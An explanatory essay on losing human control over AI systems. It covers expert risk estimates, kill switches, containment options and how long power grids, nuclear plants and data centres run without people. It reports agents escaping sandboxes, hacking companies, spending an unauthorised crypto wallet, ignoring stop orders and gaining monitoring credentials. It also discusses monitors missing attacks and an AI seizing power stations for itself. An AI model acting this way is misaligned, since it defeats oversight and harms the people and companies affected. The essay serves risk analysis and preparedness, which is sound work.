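# Loss of human control over AI: a machine-run world, infrastructure collapse and what would be left

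## What loss of control means and what would have to follow

In the study of artificial intelligence, loss of control means that one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. General-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots and the agents that write software, can do many kinds of task. A system that causes a loss of control is called a rogue AI, whether or not it aims to do harm. Samuel Butler explored the idea in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, and Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the concern in the early decades of computing. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI to report loss of control as a critical safety incident.

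Some people go further and suggest that if humans permanently lost control, AI systems might keep running, machines might come to dominate the physical environment, and human-built infrastructure might collapse almost everywhere. These are separate claims, with evidence from fields as different as computer security and electrical engineering, and at least two of them are hard to reconcile.

### The definition and its rivals

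The wording above follows Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts and on advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. The 2025 edition used the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The 2026 report makes it clearer that a case still counts if people regain control, provided they suffer terrible losses in doing so.

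Other definitions include much less severe cases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, point out that, read literally, this could include a model that cheats on a test, which already happens. They doubt the code's drafters meant this.

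Writers also disagree about how people would lose control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature by whether the AI actively undermines control or people passively stop exercising it, and by whether this takes moments or years. Bengio and colleagues' chapter covers only cases where the AI actively undermines control. The Singapore document covers both, and adds that people might release a highly autonomous system on purpose.

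*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because enough disruption will end human control by itself. Suppose faulty AI software threw a national power grid into disorder. People would no longer control the grid, and neither would anything else. So showing that people would lose control is not enough to show that machines would be in charge.

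### How divided the experts are

Bengio and colleagues find that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it could end in human extinction. They trace the disagreement to whether AI systems will become capable enough to undermine control, whether the systems will tend to use their capabilities that way, and whether people will deploy those systems where they have the access to do it. In February 2026, before most of that year's incidents, the researchers judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but at levels too low to cause a loss of control.

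People in the field often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some mean extinction by this, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers also combined outcomes, asking for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority of very high answers pulled the average up. The choice of respondents matters at least as much as the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes putting an adapted version of the question to an audience at Harvard who had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Before the talk, their mean answer was 50.5%.

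*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. The panel of 272 rated 24 kinds of AI risk. They put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human intentions, at about 17% if companies and governments carried on as before, and at 9% if they took pragmatic precautions. But "catastrophe" included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would count if the losses were large enough. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced figures between 0.01% and 0.35% for the same date.

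The most recent estimates come from Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of its expert panel in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The median expert's answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
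| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The same panel's median estimate was a 62% chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. Forecasters disagreed about the larger disaster partly because some expected smaller ones to come first and frighten governments into action.

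O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as having privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their survey, with 4,260 responses from mid-2024, asked each researcher what worried them most. Malicious use came top with 11%, while only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control. The objection has some force, because probability estimates vary so much with the wording of the question. But the survey didn't measure how likely researchers think extinction is. Someone who puts it at 5% may well worry more about jobs, and the responses are two years old in a fast-moving field.

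All of these figures are about harm to people. None of them estimates the chance that machines would go on running afterwards.

### Severity and persistence

Stix and colleagues searched 130 works for concrete descriptions of a loss of control and found 40 scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the cost of the outcome. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, two involve the disruption of critical national infrastructure, and the rest include engineered pandemics and war.

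They then placed the 12 on two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which covers both stopping the AI from doing more and halting whatever process it has already set off. Interrupting the harm is like stopping a row of dominoes partway; it does not require standing the fallen ones up again. For both axes they used economic cost as a stand-in, on a logarithmic scale:

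score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A cost of one dollar scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71.

Two thresholds divide the scale into three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes limited harm and is easy to stop. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. The upper limit is about $1.4 billion in losses (a score of 62), adapted from the figure that the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to mark a cyberattack on data as a national-level event. Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control at all.
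- **Bounded loss of control** does great damage, and people can contain it with difficulty. In one scenario from the literature an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and people eventually pull the systems offline while the AI resists. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe as possible and permanent. The example is human extinction.

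The degrees are useful, but the graph behind them cannot show an event that scores high on one axis and low on the other. Stix and colleagues used the same dollar figure for severity and persistence because they judged that the two roughly coincide in these scenarios, so every point lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore omits an important case, permanent disempowerment in which most people live on. They left it out because they considered its cost too uncertain to estimate.

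### Adversaries and accidents

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) does allow for that case. It starts from the two halves of the international report's definition. If regaining control is extremely costly, people need a plan for doing it, beginning with containment, which means cutting off what a rogue AI runs on. If regaining control is impossible, only earlier preparation is useful. Gruetzemacher adds that an impossible case need not end in extinction and could leave people alive but marginal indefinitely.

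Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly cases by their cause. In adversarial loss of control, an advanced AI system intentionally works to undermine human control. The standard example is a system that seeks power because its developers failed to align its goals with theirs. Accidental loss of control happens without such intent. Many AI agents might interact too fast for anyone to intervene, or compete automatically for resources and drain an energy system or a financial market. People might also depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to manage without it, or cannot agree to switch it off.

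The distinction matters in practice because an adversary adapts to whatever people do against it, whereas an accident stops once someone breaks the links that drive it, much as a stock exchange halts trading in a crash. That seems right for runaway trading software, but it fits long dependence on AI less well. If nobody remembers how to run the water supply without AI, shutting off the AI also cuts off the water.

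### Four premises

Four things would have to be true for a loss of control to leave machines running the world, or to leave the world's infrastructure in ruins with rogue machines still operating.

1. People lose control of one or more AI systems and do not regain it.
2. The systems keep running despite attempts to stop them.
3. What the systems run on survives without people, or machines rebuild it.
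4. Machines displace people, or human infrastructure collapses.

The first premise excludes every bounded loss of control, because people eventually contain it. It also excludes every case in which regaining control takes extreme sacrifice but people succeed.

The second is different from the first. People might never regain control of a system, yet it could still stop for good on its own when the power fails.

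The third premise is about engineering. Gruetzemacher lists five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI system: data centres, networks, robots, production, and the generation and distribution of electric power. A system needs all five to function globally, though some of them may be enough to keep it going locally. People operate, repair and supply all of these today, so the premise concerns what happens when they stop.

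The fourth premise is two premises joined by "or". They need different support, because displacement requires machines that work well and go on working, while collapse requires that very little works.

The probability of a chain like this is the product of the probabilities of its premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. As an illustration, if each of the four premises had an even chance on those terms, the whole chain would have one chance in sixteen. The assumption matters because the premises are not independent. An AI able to defeat every attempt to switch it off would presumably also be good at keeping a power station running.

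### Three end states

Suppose people do not regain control. The physical world could then settle into at least three conditions, which differ in what still works.

In a *machine economy*, AI systems run mines, factories, power plants and computers, mainly for their own upkeep and growth. This requires self-sufficient AI, which could keep copying itself and its hardware even if every human died.

An infrastructure collapse is the loss of electricity, communications and industry over most of the world, for long enough that nobody can simply restart them. It leaves a world of *dead electronics*, in which computers and robots still exist but no longer work.

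Under *salvage*, some machines keep running on parts taken from others. Nothing manufactures new ones, so the stock of usable parts can only shrink.

These conditions describe the machines but don't determine what happens to people. Survivors could live on the margins of a machine-run economy, or they could farm among data centres that no longer run.

The first two are in tension. Machines that dominate the physical environment need working power stations, and factories to replace what wears out, and a world of debris has neither. Evidence for one outcome therefore tends to count against the other. If power grids fail soon after their operators leave, dead electronics becomes more likely and a machine economy less likely; if robots can repair a substation without help, the reverse holds. Gruetzemacher's most drastic form of containment relies on AI's need for infrastructure. People would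 shut down power and production themselves because a rogue AI could not do without them either, though this would probably deprive billions of food, water and medical care. Anyone who predicts both machine dominance and near-universal collapse has to place them in different regions or at different times. Machines might hold a few working regions while the rest of the world loses power, build an economy that later fails, or rebuild one from the wreckage. Each of these possibilities needs its own evidence.

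## Whether people could still switch the systems off

People who warn that an AI system could become impossible to shut down may mean that nothing humans can do would stop it, that stopping it would be disastrous for everyone, or that people could stop it but would choose not to because too much of society depends on it.

What happens next depends on which of these is true. Machines that nobody can stop will run for as long as their hardware and power last. If people stop them but cause ruinous damage by doing so, the result is closer to infrastructure collapse than to a machine economy. If people decide to leave the machines on, they will presumably keep supplying electricity and spare parts too, so it does not yet matter whether the machines could manage alone.

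### From one program to the power supply

In March 2026 Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make sure that AI agents behave, watched her own agent delete her emails in bulk. According to Krueger (2026), in *Rogue AI is already here*, she told it several times to stop, but it carried on until she forcibly shut it down. An instruction works only if the system obeys it. Cutting off what the program runs on does not need the system's cooperation, and people can do that at several levels:

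| Level | What people do | What else stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program | End one agent's session or block its passwords | The task it was doing |
| Model | The developer stops running the model for anyone | Every product built on that model |
| Data centre | Operators switch off a site | Unrelated businesses and services that share the site |
| Network | Operators cut links between sites or countries | Payments, traffic control, much industrial control and military communication |
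| Power supply | Utilities cut off a region | Nearly everything, including water and hospitals |

Governments can already restrict access to particular AI models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily blocked access to new models from the AI company Anthropic, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

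Switching off a single data centre is of limited use against the strongest AI systems, because they run across many computers and sites. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* says there is "no single plug to pull". Gruetzemacher expects few incidents in which closing two or three data centres would be enough. Either the problem is confined to one site, or the system has already spread widely and people have to consider cutting off the network and the power supply. Those measures are much more likely to reach the AI, but only because they cut off everyone else too.

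### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. The models had fewer safeguards than its public products. Working as agents, they escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the early signs to late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. In early July a security team rebuilt the service the agents had used to get out, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were online again. Over the next few days they ran their own code on 41 of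 Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one.

On 19 July another alert finally led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. It then quarantined the main model's weights (the numbers set during training that make up the model) and delayed training of its newest systems. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the agents had already hacked another company before staff shut them down.

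This is weaker evidence of an unstoppable AI than it first appears, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents by ending the tests. The agents were acting on other companies' servers, but OpenAI was still running the models behind them. The clean-up in early July failed because it closed one way out and left the agents running. For more than seven weeks, nobody decided to end the tests.

OpenAI attributes the break-in mainly to agents trying to cheat on the test, often on tasks that none of its models had solved. An AI trying to avoid shutdown would be harder to deal with. The same agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring. An AI with a reason to use that access might have interfered with the tools staff needed to notice it.

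By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made a payment from it. OpenAI found out in September.

An OpenAI agent also hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June. It opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The company took months to disclose this, which infuriated officials, according to Kobie (2026) in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. Some of the delay was in Canberra, according to emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare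 breach* (2026). By the time the hack was disclosed, a kill switch could not have stopped it, because the agent had finished three months earlier.

The published cases are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. OpenAI's reporting is voluntary, as an analyst points out in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026). *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list compiled by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Twenty-one come from Anthropic's documents and three from OpenAI's, which probably reflects which companies publish incidents more than whose agents misbehave.

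Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people have lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found their own way out of containment, while one of Meta's models got internet access through a testing error and then broke into another company.

Krueger calls such systems rogue. These cases do not meet the international report's definition of loss of control, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. They also do not show whether people could switch off an AI running on hardware that its developer does not control, which is the harder case.

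### Emergency brakes

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring responders to pause any activity that triggers its most severe kind of monitoring alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the default was to let the test continue unless the staff on call had a reason to stop it. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It eventually aims to make shutdown fully autonomous in severe cases.

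Other companies sell switches to businesses that use agents. MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, has one that can halt a single request, an agent or a customer's entire account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. The security firm CrowdStrike launched another in November 2026. *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents* (Subin, 2026) explains that the switch detects agents automatically but leaves a person to decide whether to stop them. It cuts an agent off from the AI model that makes its decisions, without deleting the agent's code, and works only on systems where the customer already runs CrowdStrike's software.

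All of these depend on somebody or something noticing the trouble, and that is their weakest point. Anthropic tested the monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 40 simulated attacks. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught in every trial. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, warns that a system that can stop a conversation automatically may miss problems and flag legitimate work.

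In July a Democratic and a Republican member of Congress proposed a law requiring some AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day.

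The bill has a gap because it covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a test. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the sponsors could hardly have had that case in mind.

A more ambitious idea is to build the switch into the hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would not run without a valid licence. Withholding the licence would stop an AI running on these chips even if its developer had lost track of it. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to harden them against tampering, and the countries with access to such chips would have to agree to require the licensing.

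### Three classes of containment

Gruetzemacher classifies responses to a loss of control by how much infrastructure people have to give up. Class 0 responses affect at most a single data centre, and include closer monitoring, isolating particular systems and using the companies' kill switches. Class 1 means shutting down cloud regions, cutting networks and disabling robots. Class 2 is an emergency shutdown of power and production over a wide area.

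If an AI were working to undermine human control, people would move up these classes in deliberate steps and hold each one until they had verified that the threat was gone. For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when its readings leave the safe range. A breaker should also disconnect by default if someone or something tampers with it. Companies and governments could build these breakers now with fairly little political difficulty.

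Class 1 assumes that the AI depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. Class 2 barely needs that assumption, but it would do so much harm that Gruetzemacher reserves it for when humanity is about to be disempowered. Using it would also require extremely high confidence that the threat was real, which Gruetzemacher doubts people could reach quickly. Leaders would therefore have the most reason to delay Class 2, even though it is the measure most likely to work.

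### RAND's global options

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers three ways the United States could respond by itself and at short notice to an AI that had already spread around the world.

#### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead detonated at high altitude produces an electromagnetic pulse that induces voltages in conductors on the ground. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long and could be enough to destroy small electronic parts. But a windowless building with metal walls reduces the field tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large computing sites have particularly good shielding. The pulse could therefore leave the servers working while crippling the power grid, which might still stop the AI but would also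 hurt everyone else.

The number of warheads is another problem. A single burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. At that strength, covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. For a global attack, Vermeer supposes that people needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

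(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations

There would have to be pauses of unknown length between the pulses for the atmosphere to recover. Nobody could know how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. Other nuclear powers would see what looked exactly like a first strike, and might retaliate. Even if they didn't, the attack might do more to disable humanity's response than to disable the AI.

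#### Shutting down the internet

Vermeer looks at three ways to do this. The first is to make the large backbone networks stop announcing the routes that data travels along. That would require controlling nearly all of them at once, and many are outside the United States.

Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This may be more feasible because only twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have headquarters in the United States and three in allied countries. But stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day. A capable AI might also do without the system, since it exists for human convenience.

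Finally, people could try to physically disconnect the internet. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But Vermeer judges it physically impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to matter.

Any of these would slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate, but none would remove the AI. People would have to organise its removal without the internet.

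#### AI against AI

The third option is to release specialised programs against the rogue AI. Some, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would multiply and use up the computing power the AI needs. Others, called hunter/killers, would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though they do not yet exist. A hunter/killer capable enough to defeat a rogue AI might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. Its operators could, however, give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to scrounge for computing power.

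#### What the paper leaves open

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable. This doesn't establish that nobody could stop the systems, because the paper deliberately excludes cutting power to particular data centres and anything that needs lengthy negotiation with other countries. Vermeer says that advance planning could make rapid local and national responses possible, and that cutting power to specific targets, where people can identify them, would probably be better than a pulse.

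The scenario also assumes an AI able to "survive and function without human maintainers". The paper doesn't argue for this assumption, which is reasonable in a paper about how to respond, but it means the paper is not evidence that machines would outlast people.

### Containment is not eradication

A rogue AI that people have contained may still exist, dormant or confined. Gruetzemacher warns that if people restore the networks and power without removing it, they may face the same threat again. The sure way to avoid this is to keep some of the restrictions indefinitely or replace all the network and computing equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that people would do either unless the damage were already close to existential, because they would face great pressure to turn the systems back on once the danger seemed to have passed.

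An ordinary computer worm shows how long the last part of a clean-up can take. Conficker began spreading among Windows computers in late 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. Within months, defenders had taken over the internet addresses it was meant to get instructions from, and its makers later abandoned it. Infected machines kept contacting those addresses, which let researchers count them. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) found in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later. National clean-up campaigns had made no visible difference. Infections disappeared more slowly than people replaced computers running Windows XP, an old operating system that many of the infected machines used.

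The Conficker worm shows that software can persist for years with no intelligence of its own and nobody controlling it. But it survived partly because it had become harmless, so some internet providers may not have thought it worth contacting customers. A rogue AI that threatened lives would get far more attention. Conficker also relied on people throughout, since every infected computer had an owner who kept it plugged in.

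### Does size make an AI easy to stop?

Conficker was a tiny program that could run unnoticed on a home computer. The most advanced AI models, by contrast, need racks of specialised chips and large supplies of electricity and cooling, housed in buildings that are hard to miss. Critics of the idea of an unstoppable AI can reasonably argue that the authorities know where these buildings are and can cut their power.

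I think this is the best argument that shutdown is technically possible, at least for systems like today's. Vermeer's remark about scrounging supports it, because an AI forced out of the big data centres would have less computing power than the people hunting it and might be less capable as a result. Gruetzemacher's list of survival dependencies also supports it.

But it is harder to tell what a data centre is running than to locate it. Gruetzemacher does not assume that responders could identify the sites a rogue AI was using, and thinks they might have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Some of the sites would be in other countries, whose governments would have to agree to a shutdown. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant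 resources before anyone detects it. The argument that people could switch the systems off also gets weaker if equally capable models come to need less hardware.

Because such a system needs large sites, people could probably find some way to stop it. Doing so might damage the economy, though, because the same sites run much of it.

### Deciding to use the switch

People might also be able to shut a system down but decide not to. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, people would have to weigh the certain, immediate losses from a shutdown against a danger that might turn out to be a false alarm. OpenAI's staff faced a small version of this choice on 27 June, when they stood to lose only a test.

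The more work depends on AI, the more disruptive it would be to switch it off. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that using one could disrupt daily operations around the world, and advises organisations to plan for it. *'You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026.

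The American bill is meant to make the decision easier. It would require regulators to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to make companies able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. That would help if one model went wrong and its predecessor were still trustworthy, but much less if people had to stop using AI altogether, because the backup would then have to be staff who still knew how to do the work.

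## How long power, networks and computers run unattended

A rogue AI that nobody managed to switch off would still need electricity, networks and working chips, and people keep all of these going today. One way to see how much depends on people is to imagine that everyone vanishes at once and leaves every machine as it was. The machines would then be in unattended operation, meaning that nobody operates, repairs or supplies them.

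This scenario leaves out fighting over power stations and deliberate shutdowns, which could make machines fail sooner in a real loss of control. It also leaves out the staff who, in most real cases, would still turn up for work and could keep the machines running.

### Why a grid has to balance every second

Power grids store very little energy, so power stations have to generate almost exactly what customers use at each moment. Large generators on the same grid spin in step, at a speed that sets the frequency of the current: 60 cycles per second (60 hertz) in North America and 50 in Europe. If customers draw more than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the spinning machinery, which slows down:

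fall in frequency per second = f₀ × d ÷ 2H

Here f₀ is the normal frequency and d is the shortfall as a share of demand. H is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply the whole load, and four is a typical value. At that value, a 2% shortfall on a 60-hertz grid lowers the frequency by 0.15 hertz every second, or 0.6 hertz in four seconds, unless something responds.

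Turbine governors respond within seconds by letting in more steam, gas or water. But this only works at stations that are already running with spare capacity, and people decide which stations those will be.

In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas with too little generating capacity. The grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes, according to *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022). If it had stayed there for nine minutes, relays would have begun disconnecting power stations to protect them from damage, and every disconnection would have made the shortage worse. Operators prevented this by cutting off customers.

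Automatic relays can cut off customers too, so a grid with no staff would probably survive its first few faults. But nobody would start another power station to replace those that failed.

### What stops each kind of power station

The most detailed timings come from the column *The Straight Dope*. Some time after the North American blackout of August 2003, a reader asked it how long the electricity would last in a zombie apocalypse. The power engineer who replied, writing as SDStaff Una, had spent months in control rooms around the world and also consulted nuclear operators and gas experts.

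| Type of station | What stops it | Time unattended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coal | Unanswered alarms, then empty bunkers | 12–18 hours for many |
| Gas, combined-cycle | Faults in the steam equipment, or loss of gas pressure | 1–2 days |
| Gas, simple turbine | Loss of gas pressure | 1–3 days |
| Nuclear | Anything that requires an operator's response | A few days to a week |
| Hydroelectric | Equipment failure | Days or weeks |

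Coal stations fail early because they need people to supply fuel and make decisions. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours' supply, sometimes more. Depending on how the coal is distributed, output may start to fall after only two to four hours. An alarm that needs an operator goes off every one to three hours on average.

Gas turbines need much less attention. Una once worked at a station where they ran for three days at a time, needing little more than a change of output each night and morning. The limit is the pipeline, which may lose pressure sooner if its electrical controls lose power. Gas-fired power stations therefore partly depend on the grid they supply.

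Hydroelectric stations have few controls, and their reservoirs can hold weeks or months of water. Wind and solar farms need no fuel, but most connect to the grid through electronics that follow its voltage and disconnect when that voltage is lost. A solar farm in full sunshine can therefore stop because coal stations hundreds of miles away have failed. Newer equipment that sets its own voltage and frequency can avoid this, usually with batteries.

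Una guesses that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24, much sooner than the best stations would stop on their own. After a week only a few sites, most likely near dams, would still have power. Because the grid connects all the stations, the early failures would bring down others that could have kept running. In 2003 more than 265 power stations went down within a few hours, even though operators were working to contain the damage.

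National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also predicts that fossil-fuel stations would begin shutting down within a day and bring down the rest of the grid. Tolomia's *20 things that happen to the planet when humans aren't around* (2026) gives a range of hours to a few days.

Nobody has tested any of these guesses, and power stations have changed since Una wrote. Coal then produced about half of US electricity. It now produces less than a fifth, and gas has replaced much of the rest. A modern grid might therefore get through the first day, but it would probably fail soon after the pipelines lost pressure.

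### Nuclear plants without operators

A nuclear reactor typically runs for about 500 days between refuellings, but it needs electricity from outside to stay safe, even after it stops generating its own.

When the grid fails, a nuclear reactor shuts down automatically and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The fuel stays hot because the radioactive products of fission keep decaying. A day later, this decay still produces roughly half a percent of the reactor's full heat output, or about 15 megawatts for a reactor that had been producing 3,000. Pumps have to keep carrying this heat away, and diesel generators start automatically to run them.

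A nuclear plant's backup diesel usually lasts about a week, according to Tolomia. The Russian-occupied Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine has at times had more. After one delivery, it had enough for 20 days, according to NucNet's *IAEA confirms backup onsite power sufficient for 20 days*.

Engineers call the complete loss of alternating current at a nuclear plant a station blackout. NRC's *Item A-44* explains that this can severely damage the reactor core, because many of the systems that remove heat need that current. Batteries can run a few instruments and controls for a while. NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, cites a safety study by the US regulator in which the batteries lasted about four hours. The water would drop below the top of the core about three hours after that, and the exposed fuel would then melt. The Electricity Forum's *Long outages pose risk to U.S. reactors*,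 an article from around the time of the 2011 Fukushima disaster, reports that 93 American reactors were designed to cope with a four-hour blackout and 11 with an eight-hour one.

The pools where plants keep their used fuel would become dangerous later. Without pumps, the water would warm up and evaporate, and the exposed fuel could catch fire and spread radioactive material. Tolomia estimates that cores would begin overheating within one to two weeks of the last operator leaving, at reactors across the world, of which there are about 440. That estimate fits the diesel supplies, though some newer designs can cool themselves for about three days without power, and overheating would begin sooner if generators failed to start.

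Part of this sequence has nearly happened at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. In autumn 2025 the plant lost grid power for a month and ran its cooling on diesel until workers repaired a line during a local ceasefire (AFP, *Major outage ended at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant*, 2025). It lost its last line again on 20 August 2026. More than two weeks later, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that a total blackout could follow within about ten days if neither grid power nor more fuel arrived (oEnergetice.cz, *Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant without external power for more than two weeks*).

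Diesel generators can cool a nuclear plant for weeks, but only if people keep delivering diesel. All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia had been shut down long before the plant relied on its generators, so the danger was lower than at a working plant (UN News, 2025). A reactor that was running when people vanished would have much hotter nuclear fuel when its generators stopped.

The radiation would do little damage to computers far away. But a reactor whose core has melted will never generate electricity again. If machines somehow got the grid working later, they would have lost one of their best sources of power.

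### Networks and data centres

Crump writes that most telecommunications sites have batteries that last four to eight hours. Important ones, including many phone masts and data centres, also have generators with fuel for a day or two, sometimes longer. But National Geographic gives generators a failure rate of 40% and points out that they need someone to refill the tank and check the oil.

If the grid failed within a day, most data centres would stop by about the end of the third day, and many would lose their network connections before that. A fibre link between two cities needs powered equipment along its route, so two data centres with full fuel tanks could be unable to reach each other.

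A cooling failure can stop a data centre even sooner. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. If the pumps and fans fail while the chips are running, a densely packed room can overheat in minutes. Servers usually shut themselves down before they are badly damaged.

Some sites also need a lot of water. Microsoft says data centres on land use up to 4.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, and at that rate a 100-megawatt site would need 480,000 litres an hour. Large cities in Texas must store roughly two days' normal supply. That would last longer if nobody were washing or cooking, but only half of it has to be in elevated or pressurised tanks, which can supply water without pumps.

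Few of the chips would be damaged by this point, and most would work again if the power came back. But restarting a grid is difficult even for people, because gas compressors, railway signals and control systems all need electricity before the power stations can get fuel. In 2003 operators kept an island of nearly 6,000 megawatts running in western New York and used it to restart the rest of the system days later. Una doubts that the island would have formed without the operators.

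### What an AI could do from the control room

An AI with access to the controls could plausibly do much of the operators' work, such as answering alarms, changing a turbine's output and deciding which lines to disconnect. When Una wrote, neural networks were already adjusting the controls at some coal stations. Other stations had controls that had barely changed since the 1950s, which an AI could not operate over a network.

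Cutting off customers would bring the biggest gain. Una also describes a slower catastrophe, in which operators have time to split the grid into islands, abandon districts and disable alarms that might shut down a station unnecessarily. An AI with no reason to supply homes could go further and reserve a few power stations for a few data centres.

By Una's figures, a hydroelectric station in such an island could run until an essential part failed, and a nuclear plant could run for perhaps a year or more before it needed refuelling. Coal stations keep about 45 to 60 days' worth of coal on site, which might last six months or more at reduced output. The AI would have to act quickly, because splitting up a working grid would be much easier than restarting one that had shut down.

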